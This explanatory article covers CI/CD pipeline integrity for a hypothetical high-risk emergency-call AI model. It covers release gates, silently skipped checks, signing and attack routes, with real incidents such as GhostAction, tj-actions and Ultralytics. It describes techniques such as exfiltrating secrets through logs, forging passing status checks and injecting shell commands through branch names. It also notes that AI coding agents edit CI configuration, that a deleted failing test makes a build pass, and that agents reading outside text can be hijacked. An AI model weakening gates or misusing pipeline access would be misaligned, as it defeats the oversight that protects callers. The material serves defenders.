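# Why CI/CD pipeline integrity matters for the safety and compliance of high-risk AI systems

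## What is a CI/CD pipeline, and what does it do for a high-risk AI system?

A CI/CD pipeline is an automated sequence of steps that builds, tests and packages software from developers' code, then deploys it to the machines where people use it. CI/CD stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small code changes often and testing each one immediately, and continuous delivery, the practice of keeping every tested version ready for release. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes these pipelines as workflows that turn source code into packages ready for production.

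An AI model consists largely of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that build AI systems can also use a CI/CD pipeline to train or download those weights, test the resulting model and release it. Where a model's errors could injure someone, the pipeline also produces much of the evidence that the model is fit for release. Pipeline integrity means that the pipeline ran the approved steps on the approved inputs and that nobody altered its outputs.

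### An example: ranking emergency calls

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on permitted systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into that class. The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product falls under the laws in the Act's Annex I and an outside body must assess it before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, clarified and narrowed this route. Under the amendment, a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Annex III route covers listed uses, including filtering job applications, scoring individuals'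 credit and handling emergency calls. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name, can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and cannot use the exception for a system that profiles people. The duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

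In a hypothetical example of an Annex III system, a provider sells European control rooms a tool that analyses calls to 112, the EU's emergency number, while they wait in the queue. The model gives each call an urgency score, and the tool treats calls above a cut-off as life-threatening and moves them to the front. A human call-taker still decides whom to answer and what help to send.

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and the tool is still high-risk when there is a human in the control room. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a nearly identical system as high-risk, although it only alerts the call-taker to life-threatening calls in a queue and leaves the decision to that person. A tool that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not covered. These examples come from the Commission's *Draft Commission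 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so the classification could still change. Emergency call systems are listed because, according to the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they "make decisions in very critical situations for the life and health of persons". *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), reports that control rooms are also adopting AI quickly.

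### The machinery

The invented provider keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that preserves every past version. The repository also holds a text file called the workflow, which lists the pipeline's steps and the events that start them. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, runs a pipeline service called GitHub Actions. The service can start a workflow when someone changes the code, at a set time, or when someone triggers it by hand. A machine called the runner then executes the steps.

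A step is either a script the team wrote or an action, which is a reusable block of code for a common task such as logging in to a cloud provider. GitHub runs a marketplace for actions. Someone outside the organisation writes and maintains a third-party action, which runs on the same runner as the team's own steps in that job and can share data with them.

The runner also needs secrets, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that the pipeline uses to access other systems or publish releases. An access token is a secret that a service issues in place of a password, usually with limits on what it can access and for how long. GitHub automatically creates one at the start of every job. That token works only for the repository that holds the workflow, and it expires when the job ends. Other secrets, such as a key to the cloud account that holds the training data, can last for months or years.

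### One release, from commit to deployment

Suppose a developer at the provider notices that the model underrates calls about carbon monoxide and edits the training script to give those calls more weight.

**Commit and review.** The developer records the edit as a commit, which creates a new version of the code with the developer's name attached. Anyone with write access can do this, which is why Chandramouli and colleagues treat write access as a high risk. A second developer reviews the change before it joins the main version. Under the same guidance, developers who can approve merges cannot approve their own. Public repositories add another risk, because a pipeline that tests a proposed change runs the proposer's code. For outside contributors, the guidance therefore calls for either running the code in a sandbox with no network, no privileges and no access to secrets, or waiting until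 a maintainer approves the run.

**Dependencies.** The merge starts the pipeline. A runner copies the code and installs its dependencies, the outside packages the code relies on, from a list of names and versions. These include a library for training neural networks, another for audio, and any packages those libraries need. The provider controls the list, but the packages' publishers control what is delivered under each name. A team can limit what the runner accepts by giving it the expected digest of each file, a short fingerprint computed by a hash function. Any change to a file changes its digest, so the runner can reject any file that doesn't match.

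**Weights.** The provider's pipeline downloads a speech model from a public site and trains it further on past calls that experienced dispatchers have labelled by urgency. This step takes the base weights, the labelled calls, the training script and its settings, and produces a large file of numbers that no reviewer can read the way they would read code. Many people can influence this step: the publisher of the base model, the staff who collect and label the calls, the administrators of the data store, and the author of any code that runs on the training machine.

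**Conversion and quantisation.** Trained weights often need reworking before they can run in a control room. Conversion rewrites the file in the format that the serving software reads. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, say 8 instead of 32, which makes the model smaller and usually faster. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of advice from practitioners, lists quantisation as a way to fit models onto small devices. The resulting model differs slightly from the original, and whoever maintains the conversion tool controls that change. The invented provider therefore runs its tests on the converted file, because testing the original weights would not fully test the product.

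**Tests.** A gate is a check that a release must pass before it moves on. The provider has five gates, three of which use an evaluation set, meaning examples that were not used in training. This set contains 20,000 past calls, including 1,000 about life-threatening emergencies. All the figures are invented.

| Gate | The release passes if | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the model classifies at least 92% of the 20,000 calls correctly | test script |
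| Missed urgent calls | the model misses at most 10 of the 1,000 life-threatening calls | test script |
| Performance across languages | accuracy in no language falls more than 3 percentage points below the overall figure | test script |
| Security scan | the scanner finds no serious known vulnerability in the code or its dependencies | scanning tool |
| Human sign-off | the safety lead reads the results of the other four gates and approves | a named employee |

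The second gate is needed because a model that never marked a call as urgent would still classify 19,000 of the 20,000 calls correctly, so it would pass the accuracy gate with a score of 95% while missing every emergency. The first three gates take the model, the evaluation set and the test script as inputs and produce a test report. Anyone who can edit the evaluation set, the script or the thresholds can change whether the model passes.

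A gate can stop a release without human help. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and describes pipelines that encode legal and safety requirements as machine-readable rules. These pipelines block updates that miss a safety threshold or lack verifiable provenance, the record of how an update was built. Many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings, so they don't show how many providers use such pipelines.

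**Packaging.** The pipeline bundles the converted model, the serving code and the dependencies into a container image, a package that carries nearly everything the program needs to run on another machine. Any file that the pipeline produces or ships is an artefact, including the image, the weights and the test report. The build script determines what goes into the image, and anyone who can alter that script or the runner can add to the image.

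**Signing.** The pipeline computes the image's digest and signs it with a private key. The cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity approved that digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Whoever can use the private key can sign any file, so Chandramouli and colleagues want a trusted component outside the developers' control to sign the digests of what each build used and made.

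A **registry** is a store from which other machines download finished artefacts. It holds the signed image under a name and version number that customers use to request it. Many organisations also keep a model registry, which holds successive versions of the weights. Anyone with a publishing token can add a file, and some registries also let them replace the file behind an existing name.

**Deployment.** Servers in the control rooms download the image and run it with a configuration file, as a service that ranks calls. The provider's operations staff can change this step, and so can the pipeline, because it holds the credentials for the servers.

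### What changes when the product is a model

Most of these stages would be familiar to a programmer who has never worked on AI. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* even recommends treating training as one more automated build job. But machine learning pipelines also differ from those for conventional software. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), a study of practitioners' views, attributes the differences mainly to non-determinism, dependence on data, heavy hardware demands and the need to track model performance.

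Because of non-determinism, two training runs with the same code and data can produce slightly different weights. Ordinary software builds can vary too, but engineers can often remove the causes. An ordinary test also has a right answer, such as four for a function that adds two and two. A model gets a score instead, and someone has to decide what score is good enough. Small changes in the data or training settings can change that score even if the code stays the same, so the study recommends that teams version their datasets and models as well as their code. The field has agreed on few other practices, and one participant said that "CI best practices are less defined for ML projects compared to non-ML".

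The other large difference is that a model can need replacing even when nobody has changed the code. Nirujan and colleagues explain that when incoming data drift away from the training data, the model's performance can decline while the usual indicators, such as processor load and memory use, look normal. For example, if callers start using a new name for a street drug, the ranking tool might not recognise an overdose. Many teams therefore have the pipeline retrain the model at intervals, and Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide accordingly adds continuous training to continuous integration and delivery.

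*Intelligent resource prediction for SAP HANA continuous integration build workloads* (2026) describes a pipeline for a model that predicts the computing resources software builds will need, a task that does not affect anyone's safety. A code merge or a timer starts the workflow. It extracts fresh data from the infrastructure databases, splits them into 60% for training and 40% for testing, saves both parts to a data repository, trains every configured model and records the results. The same workflow therefore prepares both the training data and the test data.

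The other pipeline, in *AI-BAAM* (2025), serves a credit-scoring model for small businesses in Malaysia. A yearly schedule or a drift alert triggers retraining, and the pipeline compares the new model with the one in use. If the new model scores better, the pipeline stores it in the model registry automatically, packages it and sends it a small fraction of live traffic before the full rollout.

The hypothetical provider retrains its model every month on the latest calls. Retraining involves no commit, so a second developer has nothing to review. The pipeline trains new weights on the new data and runs them through four automated gates. The safety lead then reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

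## Why does every later check depend on the pipeline?

When the safety lead approves this month's emergency-call model, they assume that the automated gates ran, that the file the gates tested is the one the control rooms will download, and that the test report is accurate. All three assumptions depend on the pipeline. Standard Intelligence, which publishes guidance on complying with the AI Act, concludes that if the pipeline is insecure, "every downstream assurance is undermined". That is about right for checks that run inside the pipeline but too strong for those that run outside it, although fewer checks are fully outside than one might expect.

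### Enforcement: whether a gate runs at all

A test script does nothing until the pipeline runs it. Anyone who can edit the provider's workflow file can delete the line that runs the test for missed urgent calls. The script stays in the repository unchanged, so a reviewer who looks for it will still find it, even though it no longer runs.

A pipeline can also skip a gate by accident. On GitHub, a team can mark a check as required, which should stop anyone from merging a change until the check passes. But according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job is reported as "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even if it's required. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that when one job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it, and those jobs may then not block the merge either. Suppose the provider sets the language test to run only if the accuracy test passes, and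 so marks only the language test as required. If the accuracy test fails, GitHub skips the language test and reports it as successful, and the change can merge. GitHub has a setting that makes the dependent job run even when the first one fails, but the team has to know to use it.

CircleCI, another pipeline service, announced that it would copy GitHub's rule, then postponed the change after users objected (CircleCI, *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success*). It later decided not to report skipped jobs at all, so that a required check has to run and pass (CircleCI, *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*).

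A gate can report a pass without running all its checks. In *Silent Success*, Jeon (2026) describes a release gate for software that looks for certain conditions in stored sensor readings. The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds. It had run only six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two false-positive checks, because the pipeline queried a database that wasn't ready. For the false-positive checks, the gate passed a build if it found no violations in the results it had. A check that crashed produced no result, so it added no violations to the count. The gate kept passing builds this way for about two weeks.

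The provider's missed-urgent-calls gate could fail in the same way. If the file of life-threatening calls doesn't load, the gate counts no missed calls and passes. Jeon's fix would work here too. It compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and treats any shortfall as a failure. When Jeon made that change, the next build failed immediately.

Nobody has good figures on how often pipelines mark failed jobs as successful. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) analysed 142,387 jobs from 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company. Developers had rerun about 11% of the jobs marked as successful, and 35% of those reruns came more than a day later. People sometimes rerun jobs for other reasons, so the 11% is a rough sign of distrust, not a failure rate. The study also examined 92 public reports of jobs that showed success while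 failing. The pipeline ignored a script's error code in 17 of them, skipped a script in seven, let the job continue after a security scan failed in seven, and ignored failed tests in three. Other cases came from infrastructure settings, such as time limits that were too short.

### Identity: whether the tested file is the deployed file

A test result applies only to the file that was tested. Security engineers talk about a gap between time of check and time of use, during which what was checked can change. For the emergency-call model, the gap covers packaging, signing, storage in the registry and the download to each control room.

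Suppose the model passes every gate at 14:00, an attacker on the runner swaps the weights at 14:02, and the pipeline packages the model at 14:05. The tests were sound and the report accurately describes the tested file, but the pipeline signs the altered model with its valid key, so a control room that checks the signature will accept it.

Comparing the digest of the tested file with that of the deployed file can reveal a substitution only if the attacker can't also change the recorded digest. In most pipelines, the machine that runs the tests also records the result, so an attacker who controls that machine could change both. The comparison also has to cover everything that affects the tool's behaviour, including the configuration file, which might hold the urgency cut-off. An attacker who raised the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.95 would move many urgent calls down the queue without changing the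 weights.

The same gap exists wherever a pipeline identifies a file by name rather than by digest. GitHub (2025) added a policy that makes a workflow fail unless it identifies every third-party action by its full commit hash. It also announced immutable releases, whose files and version tag nobody can change after publication.

Mix-ups also happen without attackers. Aïdasso and colleagues found reports of jobs that silently fetched outdated artefacts, and TELUS engineers described builds that were marked successful although no new image had reached the registry. A failure like that at the provider could leave the control rooms running last month's model while the safety lead's files contain test results for this month's.

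### Evidence: whether the record is true

The safety lead, the customers and any later inspector learn about the tests from records that the pipeline wrote. The simplest record is the green tick beside a change. On GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can set the status of any of its checks, so a tick doesn't prove that a test ran. A provider can reduce this risk by accepting a status only from one named app. An attacker who controls the runner can also write a false test report.

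Standard Intelligence recommends that the pipeline hash each report on creation and store the hash with the evidence. The hash exposes later edits to the report, unless an intruder can also edit the stored hash, but it can't detect a report that was false from the start.

Accurate records can also disappear. GitHub archives check data after 400 days and permanently deletes it ten days later. If a control room asks 15 months after a release whether that version passed the language test, GitHub will no longer have the record, and the provider will need its own copy.

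### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for controls of this kind since the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people who held different security clearances. The report's central idea is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may access. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

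- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a control that other people can alter.
- It must always be invoked, even when the request comes from the operating system itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, exhaustively if necessary. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, which Anderson considered virtually impossible to validate.

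A release pipeline has a similar job, since every change should pass through it before reaching the control rooms. A typical pipeline meets none of the three conditions.

Skipped jobs break the rule that the control must always run, and a model can also bypass the gates entirely. GitHub's required checks apply to merges, but the provider's monthly retraining produces a new model without a merge, so the workflow has to enforce the gates another way. An operations engineer with server credentials could also install an image by hand. Anderson found the same pattern in 1972, when memory protection generally applied to users' programs but the operating system ran with it suspended.

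A pipeline is hard to tamper-proof because its workflow file usually sits in the same repository as the code it checks, so a proposed change can edit its own tests. AI coding agents now propose such edits regularly. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 33,580 changes that agents had proposed on GitHub. Developers merged 67.77% of the 2,383 changes that altered CI/CD configuration and 71.80% of the rest. Builds succeeded about as often in both groups, and Ghaleb suggests that most configuration changes may not need extra scrutiny. Build success is weak evidence that changes to a safety gate can skip that scrutiny, because deleting a failing test can also make a build succeed.

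GitHub (2026) reports that attackers now target CI/CD automation as well as the software it builds. Its examples include attacks on the build tool Nx and on tj-actions/changed-files and trivy-action, two actions that other projects run in their workflows.

Size may be the hardest condition to meet. The provider's pipeline includes the hosting service, the runner's operating system, third-party actions, the training libraries and the compilers. A compiler can insert code that appears nowhere in the source, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984. No provider could verify the whole pipeline, but it could verify a small part. Jeon moved the gate's decision rule into a self-contained function and wrote 11 tests for it, six of which failed on the old code. A team could also put the final release decision in a short program on a separate machine, which would be easier to protect and test. The decision would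 still depend on the accuracy of the results that program received.

### Why more gates don't fix a shared weakness

A simple calculation shows how much the gates' dependence on one pipeline costs. Suppose someone attempts to release a bad change. With probability q, the attacker controls the pipeline and can defeat every gate. Otherwise, gate i catches the change with probability dᵢ, and the change gets through only if every gate misses it. The probability of a bad release is then

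P(bad release) = q + (1 − q) × ∏(1 − dᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the gates.

If five gates each independently catch 80% of bad changes, all five miss a bad change with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If the probability of a pipeline takeover, q, is 0.01, the probability that a bad change gets through is P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032, or about 0.0103. Pipeline takeover accounts for about 97% of that risk.

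| Gates, each catching 80% | Chance that the attacker controls the pipeline (q) | P(bad release) |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Five | 0.01 | 0.0103 |
| Ten | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Five | 0.005 | 0.0053 |

Doubling the number of gates cuts the risk by about 3%, while halving q cuts it by almost half. P can't fall below q, no matter how many gates the provider adds.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions, including that the gates miss faults independently when there is no takeover. The provider's gates wouldn't, because three of the five use the same evaluation set. If that set contains hardly any calls about carbon monoxide, all three could miss the same fault. Treating those three as a single gate raises the chance that every gate misses to 0.2³, or 0.008, and P to about 0.018. Pipeline takeover then accounts for little more than half the risk. Five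 gates that each catch only 30% of bad changes would let 17% through even if nobody attacked the pipeline. The case for pipeline security is therefore strongest at providers whose tests are already good. A provider with poor tests should probably improve those first.

The formula also assumes that an attacker who controls the pipeline can get past every gate. Someone who has stolen only a registry token might be able to replace a finished image but not sign the replacement.

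The same formula covers accidents if q is the chance that the gates are off without anyone noticing when a bad change arrives. If a provider's gates were off in this way for two weeks in every two years, q would be about 0.02.

Safety engineers have treated backup equipment this way for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, deals with common-cause failures, in which the same event disables several channels that should back each other up. The most widely used method is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give a formula for two identical devices, either of which can do the job alone. The average probability that neither works when needed is approximately

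[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and τ is the time between tests. If λτ is 0.02 and β is 7%, the total is about 0.0008, and the shared failures in the second term contribute 0.0007 of it. That second term stays the same in their formula for three devices of which two must work, much as q stays the same when the provider adds gates. The two quantities measure different things, though: β is a share of failures, while q is the chance of a takeover when someone attempts a bad change.

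The checklist in IEC 61508 produces β values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Real equipment has had higher values. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20% for equipment that an earlier handbook had put at 5% to 7%. For gas detectors the value rose from 7% to 15%, which would nearly double the total in the example above, to 0.0016.

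Engineers had therefore overestimated the independence of even physically separate devices. Rausand and Lundteigen list features that make devices fail together, including shared software, staff, procedures and location. Pipeline gates on the same runner could easily share all four.

The comparison is limited because engineers can estimate equipment failure rates from maintenance records, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for the shared weakness. IEC 61508 largely leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. According to its publisher, the IEC, the third edition addresses security in the hazard and risk analysis but otherwise sets no requirements on malicious action. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026.

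### How far outside checks help

A sensible provider wouldn't rely on the pipeline alone. An independent auditor can examine the model, control rooms can verify an image before installing it, the provider can release to one site at a time, and staff can monitor how the model performs. If one such check catches 90% of bad releases and shares nothing with the pipeline, P falls from 0.0103 to 0.00103, a far bigger reduction than five more gates would bring.

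In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike found that a bug in its validator had let the update pass despite problematic content. The company had released the update partly because it trusted the validator and partly because earlier updates had succeeded. It used staged releases for new versions of its main program, but The Stack, a technology news site, reported that this kind of update didn't go through them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment layers and acceptance checks among the changes the company made afterwards. A staged release would probably have caught a fault that crashed computers on arrival, but it is less likely to catch a model that misjudges one uncommon type of call.

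The benefit mostly disappears if the outside check gets its file or its report from the pipeline. An attacker who controls the pipeline can then supply a clean copy, so the check fails in the same cases as the gates. P is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032 × 0.1, or about 0.0100, roughly the same as with the five extra gates. If the check is only partly independent, P falls in between. For example, if the attacker can fool it in one takeover out of five, P is about 0.0028.

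The pipeline produces the provider's test reports, so an auditor who reads them is mostly rereading the pipeline's own records. The audit is much more independent if the auditor copies the model from a control-room server and tests it on calls the provider has never held. Verifying an image's signature at deployment stops an attacker who swapped the image in the registry, but not one who made the pipeline sign a bad image. Staged rollout works only if the attacker can't skip the stages. The provider's pipeline holds the credentials for every control room's servers, so an attacker who controls it could install a bad model on all of them at once. To prevent this, someone outside the pipeline, such as each control room's staff, would have to approve each installation.

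Monitoring in use observes the model that is actually running. The logs of the model's scores can still be unreliable, because the code that writes them comes through the pipeline in the same image as the model. The control rooms' own dispatch records are a better source, since they show how often a call-taker discovered a life-threatening emergency in a call the model had left in the queue.

Monitoring also starts after the release, so it limits the harm without lowering P. If a control room receives 50 life-threatening calls a day and tampering raises the share the model misses from 1% to 5%, the model misses two more calls a day. If staff take ten days to notice, 20 more people in life-threatening emergencies will have waited in the ordinary queue.

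## How do attackers take control of a pipeline?

An attacker could alter the emergency-call model without breaking into GitHub or defeating any encryption, because a pipeline runs code, text and packages from many people and accepts a valid token from whoever presents it. The table lists the main ways in and the most effective control against each.

| Route | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gains | Main control |
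|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen tokens and accounts | a developer's login, or an access or publishing token | everything the owner could do, often including access to the pipeline's secrets | short-lived tokens, phishing-resistant logins, human approval before a job receives secrets |
| Movable version labels | control of an action that other projects use | code on every runner that uses the label | naming actions by commit hash |
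| Outside contributions | a free account | code on a runner that holds secrets | running outsiders' code without secrets |
| Untrusted text in commands | the ability to write a title or name a branch | commands on the runner | passing the text as data |
| Poisoned dependencies | control of one package | code on the runner during installation, testing or training | fixed versions and digests, no secrets in the job that installs packages |
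| Lasting runners and caches | one unimportant job | influence over later, more important jobs | a fresh machine for each job, no shared cache for releases |
| AI agents | the ability to write text that an agent reads | whatever the agent's tools and tokens allow | no secrets or write access for an agent that reads outside text |

### Stolen tokens and accounts

An attacker who steals a token with write access to a repository can add a new workflow file without changing the product's code. The pipeline service then runs the file automatically, and the workflow can read the repository's secrets.

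GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, discovered a campaign of this kind on 5 September 2025 and named it GhostAction. The attackers had taken over the accounts of 327 GitHub users. In each repository, they read the existing workflows to find the secrets' names, then added a workflow named "Github Actions Security" that sent those secrets to their own server. They stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. Some were publishing tokens for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), the attackers don't appear to have used those tokens on PyPI, and PyPI invalidated them. But developers told GitGuardian that attackers were already using stolen cloud keys and database passwords.

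GhostAction returned in August 2026 and peaked on 8 and 9 October. The attackers used about 1,900 accounts to target more than 30,000 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026). They targeted over 35 times as many repositories as in 2025 but tried to extract slightly fewer secrets (3,174), so the number of repositories is a poor guide to the damage. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, reports that some repositories had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that the attackers worked through every repository the accounts could change. The targets included two AI projects, pyllama and chatllama, and an Uber project whose original author still had write access.

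The new version also searched each repository's full history for passwords and keys that developers had committed by mistake and later deleted. Some of the October victims had already lost secrets in the earlier waves and had probably never replaced them.

GitHub began blocking the malicious workflow on 9 October, and the attackers turned to phishing. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes an email that warned a maintainer of a login from Moscow and linked to a fake GitHub page. The page relayed everything to the real site, so it captured the password and the one-time code. It also silently authorised an app that could edit the victim's workflows. Unlike one-time codes, passkeys and hardware security keys stop this kind of attack, because they work only with the web address where the user registered them.

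Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has also held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) tested how well this worked against another campaign, which had planted more than 13,500 branches from over 850 accounts. GitHub had held every public run they checked. But the hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the attackers succeeded. Their workflow printed the secrets into its own log in an encoded form that GitHub's masking didn't recognise. The attackers downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the run seconds later, so a firewall had no suspicious connection to block. The provider of the emergency-call tool almost certainly keeps its code in a private repository, so the hold would not protect it.

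The hold doesn't catch everything in public repositories either. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures from the security company Aikido on a campaign that began on 10 November 2026. Attackers used 4,837 accounts to open test pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in 61,764 repositories, and their malware ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%. About a sixth of the pull requests went to repositories that the account's owner could change but didn't own, so a provider also depends on how carefully each outside collaborator guards a token.

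This malware, which Aikido calls wfx-loot, can defeat several protections a provider might count on. It forges passing status checks to get past branch protection rules. The attackers usually reverse their change within a minute and delete the run and its logs, so often the only trace is a missing number in the run history. The malware can also register a new identity in the victim's Azure cloud account, which lets workflows in the compromised repository sign in even after the victim has replaced every token. Zorz therefore recommends searching each linked cloud account for such additions.

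Attackers have access to many tokens. Arghire (2026) reports in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* that public repositories contained more than half a million working credentials. Developers had exposed roughly 200,000 of them after GitHub started blocking such uploads by default. McCarthy and Ramati traced other tokens to malware on developers' computers and to earlier attacks, including the takeover of the security scanner Trivy in March 2026.

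The most effective control is to avoid storing long-lived credentials that an attacker could steal. With trusted publishing, PyPI and some other registries give one named workflow a token that expires within minutes, so the repository doesn't have to store a publishing token. An attacker who can edit or start that workflow can still get a token, so a team can also require a named person to approve each job before it receives release credentials.

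### Version labels that move

Workflows usually refer to an action by a tag, a label such as "v4" that points to one commit. The action's maintainers can move the tag to a newer commit so that users get bug fixes without editing their workflows, but an attacker who takes over the action can also move the tag.

In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a change has touched. More than 24,000 repositories used it. The attackers moved its tags to a malicious commit, and every workflow that referred to the action by tag ran the new code the next time it started. Nothing changed in the affected projects' own repositories, so their reviewers had no change to notice. The malicious code wrote the runner's secrets into the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Investigators later concluded that the attackers were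 targeting particular organisations, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

A workflow that names the action by its full commit hash keeps running the old code when the tag moves. This protection is incomplete because the action can call other actions, which may be named by tag. In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a lockfile that records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, directly or indirectly. GitHub runs those commits even if a tag has moved, and administrators can make lockfiles compulsory. GitHub warns that locking a commit doesn't show that its code is safe, so a team that locks a malicious version will keep running it.

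Moved tags can remain dangerous long after an attack. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) reports that two compromised actions came back online in September 2026 with their malicious tags still in place. This again exposed thousands of repositories that still referred to those actions.

### Outside contributions and untrusted text

By default, GitHub gives no secrets to a workflow triggered by an outsider's pull request, because testing the request means running the outsider's code. Some useful jobs, such as labelling the request, need more access, so GitHub also offers a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs the project's own workflow with the project's secrets. This is safe as long as the workflow doesn't run any of the proposed code. If it does, anyone with a free account can run code that has access to the secrets.

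Attackers can hide commands in ordinary text, such as the title of a pull request. If a workflow inserts the title directly into a shell command, and the title contains characters that have a special meaning in the shell, the runner executes part of the title as a command. A simple fix is for the workflow to put the title in a variable, so that the shell treats it as data whatever it contains.

In December 2024, an attacker combined both weaknesses to compromise Ultralytics, a widely used Python library that recognises objects in images. The attacker opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained shell commands. The project's workflow used the pull_request_target trigger and inserted the branch name into a command, so the runner executed the shell commands. The attacker then planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. That workflow built and published two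 versions of the library containing a cryptocurrency miner that wasn't in the repository's source code. Days later, the attacker used an old PyPI token that the team hadn't revoked to publish two more malicious versions.

The same mistake can occur wherever software builds commands from text. In *Securing Internet-Critical Software*, rootxharsh and iamnoooob (2026) describe finding it in GNU Savannah, which hosts the source code of Bash, a command shell that comes with most Linux systems. By hiding a command in an email address, they took control of the server and could have changed Bash's official source code. They reported the flaw and helped fix 26 vulnerabilities.

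GitHub spent years warning developers about pull_request_target and now blocks attacks that exploit it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *GitHub Actions bloque enfin les attaques ciblant les pull request*. However, in *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026), LeMagIT expects GitHub's wider set of measures to work only if the whole ecosystem adopts them.

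The provider's private repository receives no pull requests from strangers, but its base speech model and audio library probably come from public projects that do. The provider can't set the rules for those projects' pipelines.

### Poisoned dependencies

When an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package, every pipeline that installs it runs the attacker's code. This happened to users of Ultralytics in December 2024 and to users of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in 2026. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's repository. The code can access whatever the job can, and a training job at the provider can access the labelled calls and the new weights.

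These attacks can spread from one pipeline to the next. Zorz describes how wfx-loot got into a package on Packagist, a PHP package registry, because the compromised repository published new versions automatically. Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened the infected version as compromised. The attackers seem to want secrets more than packages, but at least 50 of the users whose accounts they took appear to publish packages.

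The risk grows with the number of packages. Suppose a pipeline uses 300 packages, including those that other packages need, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a malicious release. If the pipeline always installs the latest version and the releases are independent, the chance of installing at least one malicious release in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. These figures are invented, but 300 packages is not unusual for a machine learning project.

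Fixed versions and digests stop an attacker from swapping the file behind a version that the team has already accepted, but they don't help when the team updates to a new version that is malicious. Many teams therefore wait a week or so before adopting a release, since others often discover malicious versions within days. The wait also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

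Some packages run a script as soon as a machine installs them. A team can set npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, to ignore these scripts, but a malicious package can still run harmful code when the program loads it. The provider can limit the damage by installing packages in a job that holds no secrets and can't reach anything on the internet except the package registry.

### Runners and caches that outlast a job

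GitHub's own runners are virtual machines that it discards after each job. Many organisations run their own machines instead, and AI developers have a particular reason to, because training needs expensive graphics processors and large datasets that take hours to copy. If a machine stays in service from one job to the next, an attacker who gets code into a minor job can leave a program behind and wait for an important job.

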